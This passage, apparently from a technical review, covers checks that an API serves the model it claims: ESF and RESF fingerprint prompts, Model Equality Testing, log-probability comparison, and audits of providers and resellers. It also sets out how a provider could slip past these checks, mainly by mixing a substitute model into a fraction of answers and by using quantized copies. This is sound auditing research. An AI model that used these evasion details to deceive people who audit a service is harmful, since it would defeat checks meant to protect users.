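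ESF produced no false alarms when the service sampled only from the 50 recorded tokens or fewer, which follows from its design. When the service sampled from the top 100, one fingerprint gave false alarms 11.2% of the time. The paper reports 2.8% for five fingerprints, but its stated rule raises an alarm if any fingerprint does, so this figure cannot be right. Five independent fingerprints would give false alarms about 45% of the time. A verifier therefore needs to know the service's sampling settings before relying on ESF.

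The prompts are also easy to recognise. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and it averaged 20 for ordinary prompts and about 5.6 million for ESF's. Adding a penalty for unnatural text reduced ESF's figure to 66, but the detection rate in that test was 27.6% with one fingerprint and 93.4% with five.

### Comparing frequencies

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, send each fingerprint up to 100 times and compare the frequencies of the returned tokens with the original probabilities. They look for prompts that maximize

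J = ‖∇H‖ − λH,

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, ∇H is its gradient with respect to the weights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours prompts whose probabilities react strongly to a change in the weights. The second favours prompts to which the original nearly always gives the same answer, which should reduce false alarms.

Their proof of the second claim is wrong. It limits the chance that an unchanged model returns anything but its top token to H/ln V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, H is 0.69, and for Llama 3's vocabulary the bound is 5.9%, although the true chance is 50%. A correct bound is easy to find. H is the average of −ln p over all tokens, and no token has a smaller −ln p than the top one, so H ≥ −ln p*, where p* is the top token's probability. The chance of another token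 is therefore at most

1 − e^(−H),

which gives exactly 50% here. Low entropy does limit variation, but much less than the paper claims.

RESF's alarms do not use the faulty bound. One alarm goes off if a token outside the recorded set appears too early. For example, if such tokens have a total probability of 0.1% in the original model, the alarm goes off when one appears in the first 11 queries. An unchanged model would set it off about 1% of the time.

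The other alarm begins after 30 queries and allows for a change of temperature, which replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^β / Σ pⱼ^β

for some number β. Setting β to 2, for example, has the same effect as doubling the logits. RESF finds the β that best fits the observed counts, then uses a chi-squared test, a standard measure of the mismatch between observed and expected counts. A change of temperature never alters the order of the tokens, so if the second token becomes the most common over many queries, no value of β can explain it.

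Hu and colleagues tested similar models and kinds of tampering. Their method detected 32% to 93% of changes with one fingerprint and at least 96% with five. The hardest change to detect was LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. False alarms occurred in 0.24% to 1.52% of tests with one fingerprint and at most 0.54% with five. As with ESF, the rate fell as fingerprints were added, which cannot happen if any single fingerprint can trigger an alarm. On an unchanged model with 0.5 billion parameters, fingerprints recorded at temperature 0.7 gave false alarms in only 2.12% of tests at temperature 1.0.

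RESF can therefore handle an unknown temperature, but checking five fingerprints may take 500 queries, compared with five for ESF. RESF's prompts are also unnatural, with an average perplexity of 5,729. Spreading their tokens through 100 tokens of ordinary text reduced the average perplexity to 32.

### Testing whether two sets of answers come from one model

Model Equality Testing uses ordinary prompts and needs no access to the weights, only a set of answers from a trusted copy. In the main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. They then measured

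D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two trusted answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two from the service, E is the average, and k is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero.

Suppose each answer is a single word. The trusted model outputs "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the service outputs "yes" 80% of the time. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability 0.52, two from the service with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.56. So D = 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

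To decide whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new groups many times and recalculate D each time. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the observed one, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same. This procedure limits the false alarm rate to 5% without assuming anything about how language models behave, as long as the trusted copy runs with the same settings as the service.

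The test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power, or detection rate, of 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even on prompts unrelated to the new training data. It always detected the substitution of one model for another, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

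Gao and her co-authors then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. They accepted both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version as genuine and flagged a service only if it differed from both, which is a practical way to allow for approved changes. They flagged 11 services. Because they set the false-alarm rate at 1%, chance should account for fewer than one of these.

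A service can fail the test even if its weights are unchanged, because the test only compares answers. For example, a service that ignored the requested temperature would fail. Perplexity's services failed every test, and samples from one of them varied less than the original model's, which a lower temperature could explain. Only two of the nine companies disclosed a modification that could alter the answers.

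### Quantized and mixed models

Cai and his co-authors tested several checks against a provider that tries to avoid detection. The table shows what each check requires from the provider and where it failed.

| Check | Needs from the provider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Text | Cannot identify its size or quantization, and hidden instructions can change the reply |
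| Classifier trained to recognise a model's style | Text | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, on 8-bit versions |
| Benchmark scores | Text | 8-bit versions usually score about the same |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Misses a provider that substitutes a fifth of the answers |
| Comparing token probabilities | Log-probabilities | Small differences between processors and programs, and not every provider returns them |

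Token log-probabilities gave the strongest evidence, because they are sensitive to quantization and minor version changes. But they also varied between two types of graphics processor and between two serving programs. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not return log-probabilities.

The results for Model Equality Testing are less favourable than the original ones. Its power stayed below 20% for smaller quantized models, even when the provider substituted every answer. An auditor should therefore measure the test's power on quantized copies of the model before relying on a pass.

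Mixing weakens the test because D depends on the square of the difference between the two distributions. If the service in the yes-or-no example uses the substitute for only a fifth of its answers, it says "yes" 64% of the time, and D falls from 0.08 to 0.0032. The auditor then needs roughly 25 times as many answers. Mixing has less effect on a search for impossible tokens. If a fingerprint exposes the substitute on half of queries, it exposes the mixture on 10%, so a 99% chance of detection takes 44 queries instead of seven.

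*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) has since applied Model Equality Testing to three companies that unofficially resell access to other developers' models, across eight model configurations. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different answers from the official ones on two sets of difficult questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a service is honest, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

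*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends the problem to 16 models and estimates what share of the answers comes from a substitute. It counts an alarm as a false positive only if the service runs the claimed model in the reference configuration. An alarm therefore does not count as a false positive if a reseller runs the claimed model with different settings, even though the weights are unchanged.
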